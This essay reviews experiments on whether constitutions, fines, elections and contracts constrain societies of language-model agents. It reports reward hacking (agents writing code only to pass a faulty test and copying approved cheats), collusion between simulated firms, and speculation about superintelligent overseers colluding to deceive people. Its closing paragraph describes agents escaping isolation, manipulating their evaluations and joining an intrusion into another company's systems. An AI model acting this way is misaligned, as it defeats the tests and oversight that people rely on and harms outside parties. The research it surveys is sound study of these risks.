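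AI may also improve fastest at work that people can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything people can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, governments would have good reason to give AI the tasks with testable goals. They might also be tempted to replace a goal such as good schooling with a more testable one, such as higher exam results.

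### Several AIs checking one another

Rost chose a single superintelligence as the simplest case and accepts that several systems with different goals could change the results. Rivals would remove the single point of failure and could also help people understand what the systems produce. Suppose one system writes a 10,000-page budget and another finds the same revenue counted twice on page 6,412. A person who could never have found the mistake can read that page and confirm it.

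This works when a person can recognise the mistake once someone points it out. But two systems might disagree about whether a policy would cause a war in twenty years, for reasons nobody else could follow. People would have to decide which system to trust, as they already do when experts disagree. Rost's second paper cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who suggested that a layperson should consider how well each expert answers the other, what most experts think, who has been right before and who has an interest in the outcome. Rost argues that these criteria do not work for the most advanced AI, because it has no community of equals to criticise it. Rival systems might form such a community, provided they did not all descend from similar models with the same mistakes.

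Unlike the programs that checked the Riemann proof, which had nothing to gain from accepting a false one, superintelligent overseers might gain a great deal by colluding to deceive people. People could offer a reward to any system that exposed such a plot. If the plot's success were worth 100 to each of three systems and the reward were 150, each would do better by reporting the others. But people would have to recognise the evidence and still control the reward. Control of the government might also be worth far more to the systems than anything people could offer.

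## Experiments with institutions among AI agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from human history or theoretical models. Researchers can now also subject AI agents (programs built on language models that act with little human direction) to constitutions, elections, markets and fines, and record what they do. These agents are not superintelligent, but the experiments test fairly directly whether arrangements designed for people also work on nonhuman minds.

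### Charters and fines

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. Their life stories were invented and included traumas, fears and hidden agendas. Over ten legislative sessions, the agents debated and passed laws. They faced a 40 percent budget shortfall and, later, a water shortage with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

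The design allowed for two electoral systems, two charters and two ways of debating. The minimal charter had a few weakly enforced rules. The fuller one had instructions for legislators and the executive to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by an AI mediator that looked for compromises. To measure power-seeking, a program searched everything the agents said and wrote for eight kinds of language, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate, and weighted each instance by severity.

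The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate, 0.92 with the fuller charter, and 0.45 with the fuller charter and the mediator. The number of laws passed rose from two to nine. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can align a whole society of agents.

Srinivasan and Patapati's results cover only first-past-the-post elections and come from a small number of runs. A bigger problem is that the index counts words. The fuller charter was part of the agents' instructions, and agents told to talk about minorities and public welfare will probably talk less about crushing the opposition, whether or not they would give up power when it mattered. Some of the power-seeking also came from the script, since the beliefs the researchers wrote for their characters included the idea that power is the only currency that matters.

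*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules prevent collusion between AI agents when collusion is profitable. Pairs of agents ran competing firms that could both sell the same two products, but could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. With no rule against this, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In a third version, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs when a program monitored the public sales figures and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension.

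Collusion stops being worthwhile when

*pS ≥ G,*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *S* the loss if caught and *G* the extra profit. If colluding earns an extra 100 and the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must be at least 200. The firms need no respect for the rule, any more than Kant's devils do. But they also received a notice about their legal standing every round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the constant reminders.

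### Norms, example and punishment

Agents also follow written rules less when they see others break them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, planned and registered in advance, with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

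When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, before there was any code to read, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

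Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a note announced that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised its author.

The agents treated an official acceptance much as lawyers treat a precedent, even though it contradicted their written instructions. Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But a rejected cheat also showed other agents working code, which may be why many of them copied it. If so, publicising a punishment could spread the offence by showing others how to commit it. The audit note tested only whether seeing another agent penalised deters cheating. The simulated firms, which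 paid fines themselves, responded much more strongly.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with nothing labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task, since no agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at a second problem.

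Early warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. An informal norm could therefore hold if somebody defended it before an official undermined it.

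One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In Hart's terms, it acted as if it took the internal point of view, following the rule even when the authorities had let a breach pass. Copying is therefore not a fixed trait of AI agents, and how developers train them may matter as much as the institution.

Agents also enforce norms differently from people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) repeated an experiment first run on human volunteers. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent before its members shared it equally. In a pool of seven, a giver got back only 0.23 of each token contributed, so a selfish agent would give nothing. Agents could choose to join a group whose members could spend tokens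 to reward or punish one another.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the human average of 18.3. Nearly all its copies joined the group with sanctions, as people eventually did. But the people punished more often than they rewarded, while every AI model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence and wonder whether cooperation based on rewards would last.

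### Elections and laws in a shared fishery

Several experiments use a simulated lake in which the remaining fish multiply each round, but overfishing destroys the stock. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader each round from four candidates, who were instructed to be anything from altruistic to competitive. The leader proposed a policy and reported on the catch, but each agent still decided privately how much to take. Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders, and caught 55 percent more in total.

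Elections helped mainly by avoiding bad leaders. In GPT-4o runs where the instructions called for honesty, groups lasted an average of 5.8 of the six rounds under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that elections are valuable because voters can correct mistakes. Elected leaders did only slightly worse when the instructions permitted lying, but candidates and voters all ran on the same model, so a lying candidate was no cleverer than the voters.

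Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. The laws took effect automatically and could limit catches, impose fines, move savings or expel members. When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving from 52.5 to 75 percent. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because with 40 runs in each condition the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

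In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five members. Self-government raised survival only from zero to 2.5 percent. Agents often proposed expelling members but almost never voted for it. A dictator who could pass laws alone raised survival to 15 percent. Starting savings raised it to 27.5 percent, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five members stayed.

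The wording of the ballot affected the result as much as the law's content. Rehm put the same expulsion law to the vote in several forms. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named a member who would leave at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters understood that the second version would remove someone, since they mentioned it in their reasons. Whoever wrote the summaries for such voters would have considerable power over them.

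### The same rules with more capable agents

Experiments that keep the rules fixed and vary the agents' ability come closest to testing whether an institution would survive a singularity. Some results suggest that it would, and others suggest that it would not.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information, tasks that needed pieces held by others, and instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing brought the sender no penalty or reward. Across eight models, general ability did not predict success. OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, mostly because its copies withheld information. When a program answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95 percent of the best possible result, so its copies could do the tasks once they had the information.

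More capable models did better in markets. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI agents trade as four buyers and four sellers. Averaged over four models, the agents achieved 89 percent of the value of the best possible trades when everyone submitted sealed offers and a central rule matched them, but only 56 percent when random pairs bargained. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules tested. Rehm's fishery experiment provides the cleanest comparison because Rehm ran the same models with and without extended reasoning.

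| Study | Task and measure | Less capable | More capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Free sharing of information, share of best result | o3-mini, 50% | o3, 17% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Common pool, tokens given out of 20 | GPT-4o mini, 14.9 | o1-mini, 5.4 |
| Chupilkin | Central market, share of possible gains | GPT-5 mini, 92% | GPT-5, 98% |
| Chupilkin | Bargaining in pairs, share of possible gains | GPT-5 mini, 54% | GPT-5, 57% |
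| Rehm | Shrinking lake, groups with no starvation | No extended reasoning, 2.5% | Extended reasoning, 27.5% |

The more capable agents seem to have done better where the rules rewarded cooperation and worse where cooperation depended on goodwill. Traders profit from every sale, but agents in Yadav's experiment gained nothing by sharing information. When Yadav and colleagues paid a small bonus for sharing, the models that had been withholding information cooperated more. Except in Rehm's comparison, though, the models also differ in their training, so ability may not be the cause. Rehm's result also has a drawback, since all eleven groups that survived through extended reasoning did so by expelling members.

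Tests of agents told to pursue only their own interest are the nearest thing to an experiment on Kant's nation of devils. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models this instruction in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by defecting. The models achieved 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation without any institution, and 80 percent when they could propose, vote on and sign enforceable contracts.

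The prisoner's dilemma, one of the four games, shows how a contract can do this. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting, since the two payments cancel out, and 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

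Reputation worked much less well, although in theory it can sustain full cooperation just as contracts can. When agents met new partners each round and could see how those partners had behaved, they achieved only 32 percent of the possible gain. A longer chain of information about past partners reduced this to 23 percent.

Unlike most of these experiments, the one by Tewolde and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the best model earned 1.14 under contracts, while GPT-4o, the oldest, earned 0.45, up from −0.13 without an institution. The researchers then simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most. Cooperation became almost complete, but GPT-4o and other weak performers lost most of their share of the population. Hart had observed that a society can extend mutual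 restraint to only some of its members, and in this simulation too the rules worked best among the models that remained.

Unequal power can defeat an institution even if everyone understands it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a shared pool in which one agent dominates the others. Across six models, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more (a correlation of −0.93), even though every model could calculate almost perfectly how the pool would regrow. Six models is a small sample, but the result supports the concern that a rule lasts only as long as the strongest party is willing to keep it.

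### Testing human rules before copying them

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) expects some human arrangements to work badly among agents. Reputation is one example, because it relies on lasting identities and people can copy, replace or rename an agent. Törnberg therefore treats theories of human institutions as a source of hypotheses. To test them, researchers would give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources and change only the rules, which historians cannot do with real countries.

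Törnberg proposes seven principles to test and illustrates them with scientific publishing.

| Principle | Problem among AI agents | Possible rule for a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents can use what others produce and give nothing back | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Accountable authority | AI editors may be biased or favour one operator | Editors give reasons, and authors can appeal |
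| Separate functions | One decision may serve conflicting aims | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance |
| Independent judgment | Copies and related models share errors | Reviewers use different models and decide before conferring |
| Criticism and correction | Agents quickly build on one another's mistakes | The journal rewards replication and links corrections to later work |
| Human direction | A capable group may pursue goals nobody authorised | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods |
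| Learning | Agents find unexpected ways around rules | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

Each rule could backfire. Agents might write worthless reviews to earn credits, or groups of operators might praise one another's work. Törnberg wants researchers to measure what a population of agents can achieve separately from whether it stays within its authorised goals, because a rule could help the agents achieve more while making them more likely to stray from those goals. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles and publishes a log of its decisions. The journal illustrates how the principles could be tested, but it does not yet show that they work.

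Vaid's experiments already support one of them. The experiments show that correction comes too late if an automatic check accepts a cheat first. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Agents made from human writing

All these agents learned from human text, so a human institution may work on them partly because they have read about it. Tewolde and colleagues found the most cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that one reason may be how often the game appears in training text. In Guzman Piedrahita's experiment, the models that gave little often justified this with ideas from economics textbooks, such as free-riding. A superintelligence that learned mostly from its own experience might not behave in these ways.

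The agents may also be acting out a role. In Rehm's experiment, when the lake could not feed everyone, 91 percent of agents accepted their own expulsion after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5 percent did after reading one about self-interest. Because changing one sentence reversed the result, it reflects the instructions at least as much as the agents. Such results are more informative about today's AI systems, which also take instructions, than about a mind with settled goals of its own.

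None of the agents was far more capable than the people who designed the rules, and the experiments gave them little chance to attack the institution. The simulated firms, for example, could choose only how much to produce, so they could not tamper with the program that fined them.

Agents with more freedom have already done something like this. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how OpenAI was testing them.
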